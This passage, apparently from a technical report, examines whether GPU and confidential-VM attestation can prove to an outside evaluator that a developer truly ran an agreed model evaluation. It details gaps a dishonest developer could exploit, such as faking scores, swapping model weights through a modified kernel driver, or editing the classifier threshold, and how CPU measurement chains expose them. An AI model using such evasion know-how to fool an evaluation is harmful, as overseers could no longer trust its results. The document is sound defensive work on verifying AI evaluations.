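NVIDIA runs a manifest service, a remote verification service and a revocation service. A user can have NVIDIA perform the whole check by submitting the evidence to the remote verification service, which returns a token containing the claims. Google Cloud's *Confidential VM attestation* points out that the user can present this token to third parties because NVIDIA signs it. In the running example, the developer's VM could request the token and forward it to the evaluator, who would only need to check NVIDIA's signature, the nonce and the claims. A modified VM could withhold a token with unfavorable claims, but it couldn't change those claims without invalidating the signature.

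The evaluator could instead run the comparison on its own computer. NVIDIA's verifier is open source, although NVIDIA now discourages running it by itself in production and recommends using it through a larger software kit. Local checking still depends on NVIDIA. NVIDIA's *Attestation using Local Verifier* describes an arrangement in which the verifier contacts the manifest and revocation services. Intel's Trust Authority service also offers a local option, which replaces the request for NVIDIA's verdict but still gets the manifests and certificate statuses from NVIDIA.

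For an evaluator who already trusts NVIDIA to make GPUs that report accurately, checking the report locally therefore improves security only modestly. But it lets the evaluator apply stricter rules than NVIDIA's, such as a minimum VBIOS version, and keep the raw evidence in case the developer later disputes the result.

NVIDIA's remote service also seems to use confidential computing. NVIDIA's error list includes failures to reach the "enclave" that checks the evidence and to download an attestation document for Nitro, Amazon's technology for isolated environments. Such a document could in principle show which verifier code produced a verdict, but NVIDIA's list of GPU claims doesn't include a Nitro document.

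### Mismatches on healthy GPUs

A mismatch can occur even when no one has tampered with the GPU. The best-documented case affects H100s on Google's cloud, where attestation sometimes fails at index 9 (the tenth record, since NVIDIA counts from 0). Google Cloud lists the failure as a known issue that it and NVIDIA are working to fix. Fully stopping the VM and starting it again clears the problem, but rebooting from inside the VM does not.

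lripoll96 documented the pattern on a VM with Intel TDX and one H100:

| Date (2026) | Event | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 19 February | VM rebooted | Failed at index 9 |
| 1 March | VM started after a full stop | Passed |
| 2 March | VM rebooted automatically | Failed at index 9 |

In both failures, the expected hash began with 4b3ed0f8 and the GPU's hash with c80a9b62. In the output lripoll96 posted, the certificate, signature, nonce and version checks all passed. The verifier labelled the failed record "Firmware" but didn't identify which firmware.

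The identical wrong value is good evidence against random corruption, and the link with reboots suggests a bug. lripoll96 suspected that the failure occurs when the VM restarts without releasing and reacquiring the hardware, in which case something from the previous session might remain in the GPU. This is plausible, but neither Google's page nor lripoll96's report establishes the cause. NVIDIA lists unsupported versions as a possible cause of mismatches, and lripoll96's VBIOS was below the stated minimum. But that can't be the whole explanation, because the GPU passed after a full stop and start.

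If the developer's GPU fails in this way, the safer course is for the evaluator to treat the check as failed, have the developer stop and start the VM, and request a new report before the evaluation begins. Otherwise a developer with something to hide could blame any failure on the known bug. The evaluator could instead add the value beginning c80a9b62 to its own list of acceptable values. This would limit the risk by admitting only one extra state, but the evaluator doesn't know what that state is or whether it is secure.

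NVIDIA has described another harmless mismatch in an advisory. On some GPUs of the H100's generation, technicians can repair faulty memory by programming fuses that permanently switch off the affected channels. The GPU then works normally, but its measurements change. Several 550-series drivers don't recognise the new values, so attestation fails until the owner upgrades to version 550.127.05 or later. The advisory also independently supports the forum reply's statement that the GPU measures its fuses.

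Here the evaluator doesn't need an exception, because the upgrade makes the repaired GPU pass. The two cases suggest that the comparison is strict and that its mistakes tend to be rejections of good GPUs, but we can't infer from them how often it accepts bad ones.

### The ready state

On an H100 in full confidential-computing mode, the driver blocks every job until software in the VM sets a "GPU-ready" bit. In the intended sequence, the VM boots, a verifier checks the GPU, and the software sets the bit only if the check passes. This sequence prevents a customer from accidentally sending private data to an unverified GPU.

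The bit protects the VM's owner but gives little assurance to anyone else. According to NVIDIA, either the attestation software or the user can set it, so the developer could skip the check and set the bit by hand. In devtools mode, the developer setting, it is already set at start-up. The evaluator should therefore ask for the report and give no weight to a statement that the GPU is "ready".

### Evidence that confidential-computing mode is on

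The evaluator also needs to know that the GPU was in confidential-computing mode. Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud described the mode as part of the report, but NVIDIA's list of GPU claims doesn't include it, and the company hasn't said which record contains it.

The commands customers normally use don't help an outsider. When lripoll96 ran two of them, they printed "CC status: ON" and "CC Environment: PRODUCTION". Both commands run inside the VM, so the developer could fake their output as easily as a local verifier's.

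A successful comparison is fairly strong evidence that the GPU was not booted in devtools mode, which is for debugging. NVIDIA states that GPUs booted in this mode "will be clearly identified, and the attestation will fail". It also lists devtools mode as a possible cause of mismatched measurements and tells users to boot in production mode. If NVIDIA's manifests work as it describes, a successful comparison rules out devtools mode.

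It is less clear what happens when confidential-computing mode is off altogether. NVIDIA advises users who can't retrieve a report or certificate chain to check that the mode is on. This suggests that a GPU with the mode off doesn't supply a report through the driver, at least with the software the advice was written for. If so, getting a report is evidence that the mode is on.

That inference has become weaker as NVIDIA has extended attestation to other uses. Kostal and colleagues write that a GPU can also respond "out of band" (through a separate management channel) so that an operator can check its infrastructure. NVIDIA now promotes attestation for anything from one GPU to a global fleet, and describes it as a check made before confidential-computing mode is allowed. If a developer obtained a report of this kind from a GPU with the mode off and presented it as evidence about E, a nonce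 wouldn't expose the deception, because the report could be fresh.

Kostal and colleagues' draft addresses the problem by using a claim called ear_nvidia_purpose, which records the context in which the verifier judged the GPU. In the sample result its value is "CC-Bounce-Buffer", which refers to the staging buffer between the VM and the GPU. A relying party can reject a result that has a different purpose. This is the most direct solution available, but an evaluator can't count on having it yet. The draft is for Intel TDX machines on Microsoft's cloud, the May 2026 version was set to expire on 22 November 2026, and NVIDIA's existing list of claims doesn't include a purpose.

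The purpose would also help distinguish between protected modes. One of NVIDIA's modes, Protected PCIe, assigns eight GPUs and four switches to a single confidential VM. It encrypts traffic between the CPU and the GPUs, but not traffic between GPUs. An evaluator who has agreed to a single H100 with a staging buffer would want to know if the developer used this arrangement instead.

Until verifiers supply the purpose, an evaluator with access to its own H100 could install the same driver and VBIOS as the developer, request reports with the mode on and in the developer setting, and see which records change. It could then try to obtain a report with the mode off, including through the management channel. If one record changes consistently with the mode, and the manifest has an active entry for it that allows only the "on" value, a match shows that the mode is on. The evaluator would have to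 repeat the experiment for new releases, because NVIDIA hasn't promised to keep the numbering the same.

Someone who controls the host can also check for the mode's effects directly. Gu and colleagues read all 16 megabytes of an H100's control-register space from the host. With the mode off, about 8% of the reads returned non-zero values and 80% returned errors. With it on, 99.78% returned zero, because the GPU's firewall hides most of its registers. The outside evaluator can't run this test, since the developer or its cloud provider controls the host, but a neutral operator could.

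Once the mode is on, the developer can't quietly turn it off while E is running. Gu and colleagues found that a new mode setting takes effect only after the GPU resets, which would interrupt the evaluation. Reports from before and after the run might not show a reset, however, because a GPU that returns to the same firmware and settings should produce the same measurements. To rule out a reset, the evaluator would need evidence from the software that was using the GPU at the time.

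## What the report leaves out: the kernel driver, the model and the application

The H100's report doesn't cover the NVIDIA driver in the developer's VM or the programs that use it. Some of NVIDIA's wording could easily lead a reader to think that it covers the driver, and perhaps those programs too. NVIDIA calls one of its two reference manifests the "driver" manifest, and Nertney describes attestation as a challenge to the GPU hardware "and its associated driver, firmware, and microcode".

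The report doesn't include a measurement of the kernel driver, which runs on the CPU. NVIDIA's *Introduction* to its manifest service lists six kinds of thing that the GPU measures: hardware configuration, firmware and VBIOS, initialisation states, runtime states, "Driver UCodes" and signed opaque data. The "UCodes" are microcode that comes in the same package as the kernel driver but runs on the GPU's internal processors.

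### The modified driver that passed

While investigating something else in early 2025, a developer compiled and loaded a modified version of an NVIDIA kernel module, one of the files from which Linux loads the driver. The GPU's measurements still matched the manifests. The developer had assumed that the driver manifest held hashes of these modules, and asked about it in the forum thread *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*

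The developer had also read NVIDIA's attestation code and understood how a GPU could measure its own VBIOS, but not how it could measure a driver running on the CPU. The developer asked whether they had overlooked a step in the SPDM exchange and what the driver manifest referred to.

According to the reply, the measured firmware includes files that the kernel driver loads onto the GPU, usually from /lib/firmware/nvidia/, but "NVIDIA Attestation does not check the kernel driver directly." The reply also said that the firmware files are part of the VM's image, so the measurement of that image presumably covers them.

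The developer concluded that the CPU's attestation would have to cover the driver, perhaps through the Linux features IMA or dm-verity, because a tampered driver could otherwise expose the session keys. Nobody answered before the forum closed the thread two weeks later.

One accidental test and a short reply are weak evidence, and the developer didn't say what the modification was. But the design makes the result hard to avoid. The driver runs in the VM's private memory, and the CPU blocks outside devices from reading that memory, so the GPU can't read the driver to hash it. If the driver sent the GPU a hash of its own code, a modified driver could send the original's hash instead. The driver that Gu and colleagues altered for their study also ran with an H100 in confidential-computing mode.

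A GPU can therefore fail the comparison because of a harmless change, such as NVIDIA permanently switching off a faulty memory channel. It can also pass despite a serious one, such as a rewritten driver controlling the GPU.

The verifier's results include a driver version, but NVIDIA defines it as a string, such as 550.90.07, which identifies a release and contains no hash of the driver module. Someone who edited the module but left the GPU firmware alone would presumably get the same string.

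### What a modified driver could do

The kernel driver holds the session keys it agreed on with the GPU. Ordinary CUDA programs transfer data through a library called the CUDA user-mode driver rather than directly through the kernel driver, but Gu and colleagues found that this library gets its keys from the kernel driver. A modified kernel driver could give those keys to the host, which could then decrypt whatever passed through the staging buffer. The kernel driver also runs with the operating system's full privileges, so a modified one could read or change the memory of any program in the VM.

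A cloud customer would worry mainly about the leak, but the evaluator in the running example has more reason to worry about substitution. Suppose the developer runs an unedited copy of E and gives it the real file W, but has modified the kernel driver. After E reads W into memory, the kernel driver could overwrite the weights with those of a better-behaved model before the user-mode driver encrypts them. E would compute a correct score for the wrong model. The encryption tags would be valid because the swap happened before encryption, and the GPU's measurements would be the same as in a run with an unmodified driver.

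According to NVIDIA's *Architecture Overview*, the attestation client also retrieves the GPU's measurements and certificates through the driver. A modified driver can withhold the signed report but can't alter it.

In Nertney's white paper, the VM's operating system guards against untrustworthy drivers by checking the signature of any driver that requests direct access to hardware. This is reasonable for a customer who controls the VM and wants to keep others out. In the running example, however, the developer controls the VM and could switch off the check, and the GPU's report would not reveal it.

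### From the driver to the final score

The kernel driver is only the innermost of several layers that affect E's result. The others are further from anything the GPU measures.

| Layer | Where it sits | What reaches the GPU, and when |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel driver | The VM's operating system | Only the GPU firmware it carries, at start-up |
| CUDA libraries | The program's memory in the VM | Commands and GPU kernels, during the run |
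| GPU kernels | Program and library files, or memory if a framework generates them | The compiled code, before its first launch |
| Model weights W | A file, then the VM's memory | The numbers, when E loads the model |
| Prompts | E's test files | The text in numerical form, with each question |
| Evaluation program E | The VM's memory | Nothing except the kernels, commands and data above |
| Outputs and score | The answers start in GPU memory, and E computes the score in the VM | The score may never reach the GPU |

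The GPU can't measure E's own code or the CPU code in the CUDA libraries because, like the driver, they stay in the VM.

The GPU kernels are a harder case, because they do run on the GPU. *WarpGuard* (Lindenmeier, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) describes how a kernel gets there. A compiler packs the machine code into the program's file. When the program calls the kernel, the CUDA runtime picks the version that suits the GPU, copies it into GPU memory and submits a launch command. The runtime never checks that this is the kernel the programmer intended.

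In confidential-computing mode, the encryption tag should show that the kernel came from the VM unaltered, but it doesn't restrict what code the kernel contains. NVIDIA must sign firmware before it can run, but customers write their own kernels, which NVIDIA promises will work unchanged.

Weights and prompts reach the GPU as ordinary data. NVIDIA generates the expected measurements when it builds a driver or VBIOS release, before a customer picks a model. If one of the compared records changed with the weights, a GPU would fail attestation once a customer loaded their own model. A record that the manifests leave inactive could vary without causing a failure, but none of the six categories NVIDIA lists refers to a customer's code or data.

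The report is usually generated before the GPU-ready stage, when neither E's kernels nor W has reached the GPU, so it can't depend on either.

The GPU doesn't sign its answers with its attestation key, but encrypts them with a session key that the VM also holds. The session key both creates and checks the authentication tags, so the VM could invent an answer and attach a valid tag. The tags protect the VM and the GPU from the host, but an outsider who has reason to doubt the VM can't use them as proof that an answer came from the GPU.

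### The same report for an evaluation and a fake

Suppose the evaluator supplies a new nonce each day. On the first day, the developer attests the GPU, runs E on W and sends the evaluator the report and the score. The next day, the developer uses the same GPU with the same firmware and settings but replaces E with F, a program that only prints "98% of answers safe" and never loads a model or sends the GPU any work.

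| Part of the report | Same on both days? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluator's nonce | No | The evaluator chose a new number |
| GPU's nonce | No | The GPU chose a new number |
| 64 measurements | Yes | The firmware, fuses and settings are the same |
| Driver and VBIOS versions | Yes | The developer installed no updates |
| Signature | No | It covers both nonces |

Both signatures verify, and both reports match NVIDIA's manifests. The fields that differ would also differ if the developer ran E twice, so the evaluator can't use them to tell which report goes with which program.

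This is an inference from the design, not an experimental result. The row about measurements is the weakest part, because NVIDIA's list includes "Runtime / Dynamic States" without defining them. A program that triggered a fault or changed a GPU setting might alter one of these records, but the record would describe the GPU's state, which many different programs could produce. An evaluator with an H100 could settle this by running both programs, taking a report before and after each run, and comparing the records byte by byte.

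The verifier's output doesn't show which program ran either. Intel's published sample result for two Blackwell GPUs has no field for a program, a container or a model, and its two entries differ only in the GPUs' unique identifiers.

Putting E's hash into the report would not prove that E ran. The nonce is the only value in the report that the requester chooses, so the developer and the evaluator could agree to set it to a hash of E combined with the evaluator's random number. But the GPU would sign any 32 bytes it received, and the developer could calculate the same hash from a copy of E that never ran. The signature would show only that somebody had the file, or at least its hash.

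### The case for leaving the workload to the CPU

NVIDIA could fairly reply that it built the report for customers who choose the program themselves. They already know what the program is, but they can't see whether the cloud provider has given them a real H100 with sound firmware, and the report is a good way to check.

Measuring the workload on the GPU would also be difficult. NVIDIA can publish expected values for its own firmware, but not for all its customers' private programs. Frameworks such as PyTorch can generate new GPU kernels during a run, so even a legitimate program may have no fixed list of kernel hashes. Confidential-computing mode is also partly meant to hide the workload. According to Nertney, the H100 switches off its performance counters in this mode because an attacker could use them to infer what a program is doing. A signed record of each customer's kernels could also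 expose the workload unless it were handled carefully.

The CPU side is a more natural place to identify the program, since everything sent to the GPU passes through the confidential VM. Intel says the CPU's protected environment manages both the data flow and the computations on the secure channel. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) likewise divides the evidence between a signed TDX report for the VM's measurement and an NVIDIA report for the GPU.

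I think this is a good defence of the design, but it also means that the GPU report alone is no evidence that E ran. Lindenmeier and colleagues, most of whom work at NVIDIA, similarly say that GPU protections of this type provide "execution isolation rather than an audit trail". Once something else has identified the program, the report can help the evaluator rule out a counterfeit GPU, or one with altered firmware, as the source of E's answers.

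### Research systems that check GPU code

Researchers have built systems that inspect GPU kernels themselves. The closest to what the evaluator wants is SAGE, which Ivanov, Rothenberger and colleagues (2022), in *SAGE*, designed for the A100, the H100's predecessor. It needs no secret key in the GPU. Instead, it uses an SGX enclave, an Intel technology that protects a single program on the CPU. An outside party attests the enclave, which then checks the GPU as follows:

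1. The enclave loads a small checking program onto the GPU and sends it random challenges.
2. The checking program reads its own code in an unpredictable order and computes a checksum from the code and the challenges.
3. The enclave works out the correct checksum and times the GPU's response. The checking program uses all of the GPU's multiprocessors and registers, so a tampered version that tried to hide its changes should take noticeably longer.
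4. If the checksum is correct and on time, the enclave and the GPU agree on a secret key.
5. The checking program hashes the customer's kernel together with a random number *r* from the enclave, and the enclave compares the result with the expected value.

The last step is

$$h = \text{SHA-256}(r \,\|\, \text{kernel code})$$

This gives the enclave a fresh hash of the GPU code, which the H100's report lacks. But anyone using SAGE has to trust the GPU driver and the CUDA runtime, which both run outside the enclave. SAGE also depends on precise timing, and Ivanov and colleagues found it very difficult to control the A100's instruction timing without NVIDIA's help, partly because the A100 has no direct way to clear its instruction cache. A version for the H100 would need new machine code and new time limits, and would have to handle the encrypted link.

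*Honeycomb* (Mai, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) removes the driver from the trusted software. It runs each application in an SEV-SNP VM, where a small security module intercepts attempts to load or launch GPU kernels. Before a kernel can run, a validator analyses its machine code to check that it never reads uninitialised registers, jumps only to permitted places and accesses only permitted regions of memory. If the validator can't prove that an access is safe, the programmer has to add a runtime check to the kernel. A separate monitor regulates the driver's interactions with the GPU. The team ported 23 applications to the system, and large language models ran about 2% slower.

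Honeycomb checks that a GPU kernel keeps to its own memory, but it doesn't identify the kernel. A kernel that returned invented answers would pass if it met the memory rule. The evidence an outsider gets comes largely from the CPU, because the application attests its VM and the security module inside it. The prototype used an AMD RX 6900 XT graphics card.

WarpGuard, the 2026 system from Lindenmeier and colleagues, comes closer to an audit trail. For each kernel launch, it records a counter, a hash of the kernel's instructions, the number of threads, and the place in the CPU program that made the call. A verifier can compare these with a list of permitted launches. This would catch a program that swapped one approved kernel for another, which a list of approved hashes would miss. WarpGuard can also trace the execution path inside each kernel. On eight image-processing models, function-level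 tracing cut throughput by a factor of 1.9 to 6.9, and the most detailed tracing cut it by a factor of up to 120.

The prototype is not yet secure against a developer who wants to cheat. It assumes that the operating system, the driver and the CUDA runtime have not been tampered with, and a person has to compare the launches with the permitted list by hand. It also identifies kernels with FNV-1a, a fast 64-bit hash that offers little protection against someone who constructs a second kernel with the same value. A stronger hash would easily fix this last problem. Kernels that a framework generates during a run would be harder to handle, and Lindenmeier and colleagues leave them for future work.

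None of these prototypes ran on an H100 in confidential-computing mode. Lindenmeier and colleagues expect their approach to carry over to servers with separate GPUs, but they tested it on a Jetson Orin Nano, a small board for robots and other devices. Even with a complete and accurate record of kernel launches, an evaluator probably couldn't tell W from a better-behaved model with the same architecture, because both would use the same kernels. The evaluator would still need a hash of the weights, and on an H100 would have to rely on software in the confidential VM to compute it.

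## How a confidential VM's measurements can identify the program

Software in the confidential VM can hash E and the weights W, but the developer controls the VM and could edit that software. The CPU's report can expose such an edit because the CPU measures the VM's first contents before any of the VM's code runs, and each piece of software can then measure the next before starting it. If this chain reaches E and W without a gap, the CPU's signed report identifies both.

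### Intel TDX: a launch measurement and four runtime registers

A TDX report contains five measurements of the VM's software, each a 48-byte SHA-384 hash. The launch measurement, MRTD, records how the host built the VM. Intel (2025) sets out the procedure in its specification for the TDX module, the software that manages confidential VMs on Intel's CPUs:

1. The host begins building the VM, and the module starts a new hash.
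2. The host adds pages of memory one by one, and the module mixes each page's address into the hash.
3. For pages whose contents matter, the module also mixes in the contents, 256 bytes at a time.
4. The host finishes the build. The module fixes MRTD and refuses to add more pages in this way.

The host decides which pages go through step 3, but it can't hide code by skipping a page, because leaving out a page's contents also changes MRTD. In practice, the VM's initial contents are the virtual firmware, a small program that starts the operating system. Google Cloud, for example, records the firmware in MRTD and the rest of the boot process in the runtime registers.

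The four runtime registers, RTMR[0] to RTMR[3], start as zeros. Software in the VM can't set them to a value of its choice. It can only extend them:

$$\text{RTMR}_{\text{new}} = \text{SHA-384}(\text{RTMR}_{\text{old}} \,\|\, x)$$

Here *x* is the digest of whatever the software has just measured. If the firmware extends a register with digest *a* and then *b*, the register holds H(H(0 ∥ *a*) ∥ *b*), where H is SHA-384. Adding *b* first would give a different value, and nobody knows how to find a digest that would return the register to an earlier value. A program that starts later can therefore add to the record but can't remove its own entry.

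The final hash doesn't show what went into it, so the VM also keeps an event log, a list of the digests in order. The evaluator starts from zero, repeats each extension in the log, and compares the result with the signed register. If a developer sent an edited log, the result wouldn't match the register.

What each register records depends on software conventions, which vary. *Intel TDX Demystified* (2023) describes RTMR[1] as recording the kernel, its boot parameters and the initrd (a temporary file system used at start-up). *SoK* (2025), a survey of confidential VMs in public clouds, describes RTMR[1] as recording only the operating system's code, and RTMR[2] as recording the parameters and initrd. The evaluator needs to know which convention the VM's firmware follows.

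To get a signed report, software in the VM first asks the TDX module for a report and supplies 64 bytes of report data. The CPU authenticates the report with a key that only the CPU can use. A separate protected program on the same machine, usually Intel's quoting enclave, checks the CPU's authentication and signs a version called a quote, which outsiders can verify.

### AMD SEV-SNP: a single launch measurement

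On AMD's CPUs, a small security processor measures the VM as the host loads it. Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026), in *AMD SEV-SNP*, describe a hash that grows with each page. In simplified form, the digest after page *i* is

$$d_i = \text{SHA-384}\big(d_{i-1} \,\|\, \text{SHA-384}(\text{page}_i) \,\|\, \text{address}_i \,\|\, \text{type}_i \,\|\, \text{permissions}_i\big)$$

Changing one byte, loading a page at another address or loading the pages in another order all change the final digest. AMD's firmware specification lists this digest in the signed report, along with two fields that other parties fill in:

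| SEV-SNP field | Size in bytes | Who sets it | Closest TDX field |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEASUREMENT | 48 | The security processor, at launch | MRTD |
| HOST_DATA | 32 | The hypervisor, at launch | MRCONFIGID or MROWNERCONFIG |
| REPORT_DATA | 64 | Software in the VM, with each request | REPORTDATA |

The host chooses HOST_DATA, so by itself the field proves nothing about the software. It becomes useful when the launch measurement covers a program that reads HOST_DATA and runs only a container whose hash matches it. An evaluator could then accept one launch measurement for many evaluations and check HOST_DATA to see which evaluation the VM was allowed to run. *tsm* (2025), a set of proposed changes to Linux, lists checking the VM's configuration as a use for HOST_DATA and MRCONFIGID.

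SEV-SNP has no runtime registers. If the host passes the kernel directly to the firmware, the launch measurement typically covers the firmware, kernel, initrd, kernel command line and initial CPU state. It doesn't cover disks that the VM mounts later or code that it downloads, so the evaluator needs another way to identify those.

One way to measure software that loads after launch is to put its hash in something the launch measurement already covers, such as the kernel command line. The other is to use a virtual TPM, a software version of the security chip in many PCs, whose registers follow the same extension rule as Intel's. If the virtual TPM runs on the host, a compromised host can falsify its records, as Rezabek and colleagues point out. It can instead run inside the confidential VM, at a higher privilege level than the operating system. The launch measurement then covers it, and even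 someone with full control of the VM's operating system can't rewrite its registers.

### From the firmware to E and W

On a TDX machine, the complete chain could look like this:

1. The TDX module measures the firmware into MRTD.
2. The firmware measures the kernel, initrd and command line into RTMR[1].
3. The command line contains a hash that fixes the whole root file system, the disk that holds the operating system's files.
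4. The root file system contains the NVIDIA kernel driver, the GPU firmware files and a small launcher program.
5. The launcher hashes E, its settings and W, extends RTMR[3] with the results, and then starts E.

Step 3 relies on dm-verity, a Linux feature for read-only disks. It divides the disk into blocks and hashes each one, then packs the hashes into new blocks and hashes those, repeating this until a single root hash remains. In the Linux kernel documentation's example, the disk has 32,768 blocks of 4,096 bytes (128 megabytes), and each block of hashes covers 128 blocks on the level below. When the kernel reads a block, it checks the hashes from that block up to the root. The kernel therefore doesn't have to hash the whole disk at start-up, and it detects a change to any file when a program tries to read the changed data.

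With the check_at_most_once option, dm-verity checks each data block only the first time it is read. The Linux kernel documentation warns that this misses changes made while the system is running. A host that controls the disk could supply the correct block on the first read and an altered one later. If the dm-verity settings are on the command line, RTMR[1] covers this option, so the evaluator can check that it's off.

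The GPU can't measure the kernel driver, but in this chain the driver is a file on the root file system. The modified driver that passed GPU attestation in 2025 would therefore have changed the root hash, and with it the command line and RTMR[1].

The chain of measurements can easily stop before it reaches the application. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) criticize Confidential Containers, a widely used open-source project, for this in *Implement Kubernetes Pod-Level Remote Attestation for Confidential Workloads on dstack*. They write that the project measures the VM's operating system but not the container images, so a verifier can confirm that a trusted kernel is running without learning which application runs on it.

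The measurements can include the container in several ways. Secret Network, a blockchain platform that offers confidential VMs, adds the file that lists a customer's containers and settings to its SEV-SNP launch measurement. *tsm* suggests extending a runtime register with a container image's measurement before running the image, as in step 5 above. *C8s* (Asad, McClurg and Andrade, 2026) describes a system that rejects any container whose digest isn't on a signed list. With a list, the evaluator learns only that the container was one of those approved, which doesn't prove that E ran if the list also includes an easier version of E.

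Yang's team runs several groups of containers, which Kubernetes calls pods, in one TDX VM and uses the report data to identify the pod that requested a quote. A measured program, the agent, hashes each pod's specification, including its images, commands and environment variables. When a pod requests a quote, the agent uses the kernel to identify the process that made the request and puts a hash of that pod's identity in the report data. A pod therefore can't get a quote that identifies it as another pod. However, the specification may refer to an image by a name such as "evaluation:latest", which the developer could later attach to a different image. The evaluator should require a specification that names each image by its digest.

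The weights need similar care because they usually sit on a disk that the host controls. If the launcher hashed W from that disk, and E later read the file again, the host could supply the real weights for the hash and different ones for the evaluation. The launcher can prevent this by copying W into the VM's private memory and hashing that copy. An 8-billion-parameter model stored at two bytes per parameter needs 16 gigabytes, which fits easily in the 320 gigabytes of memory on the Azure machine described earlier. For a model too large to copy, the launcher could put W on a separate dm-verity disk and record the root hash.

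### Secure Boot, file measurement and a fully measured image

Some systems use Secure Boot, which is looser than fixing the whole disk with one hash because the VM accepts any software that carries an approved signature. Google Cloud recommends Secure Boot for confidential VMs with GPUs because it allows only drivers signed by the Linux distribution to load. The driver sets up the encrypted session with the GPU, so Google treats a genuine driver as the basis for trusting the GPU's attestation.

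A signature check accepts any driver with an approved signature, including an old release with a known flaw, whereas a hash check accepts only one driver. The evaluator would also have to check the firmware settings, which Rezabek and colleagues' mapping places in RTMR[0], in case the developer had switched Secure Boot off or added its own signing key. Secure Boot also doesn't check ordinary programs such as E.

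The Linux kernel's Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA) hashes files before programs use them, adds each hash to a log, and extends a register. Intel's *Runtime Integrity Measurement and Attestation in a Trust Domain* explains how to use a TDX runtime register for this. A policy sets which files IMA hashes, and one built-in policy covers every program that runs, code libraries, and files that the administrator account reads. IMA's measurement feature only keeps records, but a separate feature, appraisal, can block files whose hashes don't match stored values.

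The evaluator can use IMA to see which files the VM used, including programs started after boot, but the log is long. Programs may start in a different order each time, which changes the register's final value, so the evaluator has to replay the log and compare every entry with a list of acceptable files. IMA also doesn't measure code that a program generates in memory, because there is no file to hash.

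Intel's support for IMA on TDX needed kernel changes that Intel warned standard Linux might never include. In June 2025, other developers proposed a general way to connect IMA to TDX and other hardware. Bottomley (2025), in *IMA Root of Trust (RoT) Framework*, objected that the proposal duplicated the system Linux already had for confidential VMs. Intel expects IMA to work without kernel changes on VMs with a virtual TPM.

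| Method | What it lets the evaluator establish | Main weakness for the evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Secure Boot | The driver has an approved signature | Many drivers qualify, and E isn't covered |
| IMA measurement | Which files the VM used, within the policy | A long log to check, and no record of code generated in memory |
| Fully measured image | The VM started from one exact set of files | Every update needs a new expected value |

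A company with thousands of VMs and frequent updates may reasonably prefer signatures. The evaluator in the running example has one VM and can agree on the software in advance, so a fully measured image is the better choice. Adding IMA could help if the image allows new programs to start later.

### The running example in digests

Suppose the developer and evaluator agree on a TDX image with the five-step chain above. They combine the kernel, initrd and command line in one file, which Linux developers call a unified kernel image. Let *k* be its hash, *e* the hash of the container image E, *c* the hash of E's settings, and *w* the hash of the weights. The expected registers are

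$$\text{RTMR}[1] = H(0 \,\|\, k), \qquad \text{RTMR}[3] = H\big(H(H(0 \,\|\, e) \,\|\, c) \,\|\, w\big)$$

(Real firmware records a few more boot events in RTMR[1], and the evaluator would have to include those.)

The evaluator calculates the values before the run:

1. It works out MRTD from a copy of the firmware.
2. It builds or obtains the unified kernel image, checks that the command line contains the right root hash, and calculates *k*.
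3. It hashes its own copy of E and the agreed settings to get *e* and *c*.
4. It takes *w* from the developer, who committed to it earlier.
5. It combines the digests with the extension rule.

The evaluator checks the quote's signature, confirms that the VM wasn't running in a debugging mode, and compares the registers with their expected values. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel® TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (Patidar, Bindra and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses a similar comparison to protect customers' VMs on strangers' machines. The system calculates the expected boot measurement as it builds each image, and releases the key to the VM's disk only if the quote matches, so the disk stays locked if the kernel, initrd or firmware has changed.

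Suppose E counts an answer as unsafe if a classifier gives it a score above 0.5, and the developer raises that threshold to 0.9. The container's hash changes from *e* to an unrelated value *e′*, and RTMR[3] changes with it. MRTD and RTMR[1] stay the same, as does everything in the GPU's report except the nonces and signature. The event log lists *e′* where the evaluator expected *e*, so the evaluator can tell that the container changed and the weights didn't.

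| What the developer does | Digest that changes | Register that reveals it |
|---|---|---|
| Edits one line of E | *e* | RTMR[3] |
| Runs E with different settings | *c* | RTMR[3] |
| Substitutes a better-behaved model | *w* | RTMR[3] |
| Modifies the NVIDIA kernel driver | *k*, through the root hash | RTMR[1] |
| Installs an older driver with a valid signature | *k*, through the root hash | RTMR[1] |
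| Edits the launcher so that it records *e* but runs another program | *k*, through the root hash | RTMR[1] |

The last row matters most because software in the VM with enough privilege can extend RTMR[3] with *e*, *c* and *w* without running E. RTMR[3] is good evidence only because RTMR[1] shows that the agreed launcher controlled it. An evaluator who checked only RTMR[3] would mostly be relying on the developer's claim that E ran.

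An SEV-SNP machine needs a different arrangement, in which the launch measurement would cover the launcher through the kernel command line and the root hash. The host would put a 32-byte hash of *e*, *c* and *w* in HOST_DATA, and the launcher would refuse to start E unless the files matched the hash. Asad, McClurg and Woodhead recommend sev-snp-measure for calculating the launch measurement from the firmware, kernel, initrd, command line and number of virtual CPU cores. The evaluator has to know the number of cores because the measurement includes the initial CPU state.

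### What the evaluator needs beforehand

A signed hash is useful only to someone who knows which software produces it. For the base image and E, the evaluator needs either the exact files, or the source code and a build process that always produces the same files. Compilers often make the files differ between builds by adding the date or a folder name to their output.

Wilde, Gutfleisch and colleagues (2026), in *They don't care about this*, tested how often outsiders can match a measurement to source code in 115 applications that use Intel SGX, TDX or SEV-SNP. For 88 of them, the developers hadn't published both the source code and a measurement or finished program to compare it with. The team reproduced the measurement for 10 of the other 27, and 3 of those 10 required unpublished information from the developers. One project's measurement matched only after the team learned the name of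 the developers' build folder. Two others created a new certificate during every build, which made a match impossible.

Most of these applications used SGX, so the results are weaker evidence about confidential VMs. All four SEV-SNP applications with published source code and a reference were reproducible. For the only comparable TDX application, Secret Network's, MRTD and one runtime register matched, but the other three runtime registers didn't. Wilde and colleagues couldn't find the cause, and the developers didn't reply.

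These results are discouraging for a member of the public who wants to check a company's software, but our evaluator can make a reproducible build a condition of the evaluation and choose suitable build tools. In the study, 3 of the 7 non-academic projects built with Nix, Bazel or Yocto were reproducible, compared with 3 of the 57 that didn't specify a build system. Yang's team also reports that its operating-system image builds identically every time.

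The evaluator could avoid the problem by building the image itself and sending it to the developer. It would then know the right hash without anyone having to reproduce the build. But the software will handle the developer's secret weights, so the developer might object and want to confirm that the image matches source code it has read. A reproducible build lets both sides confirm this, whichever of them built the image.

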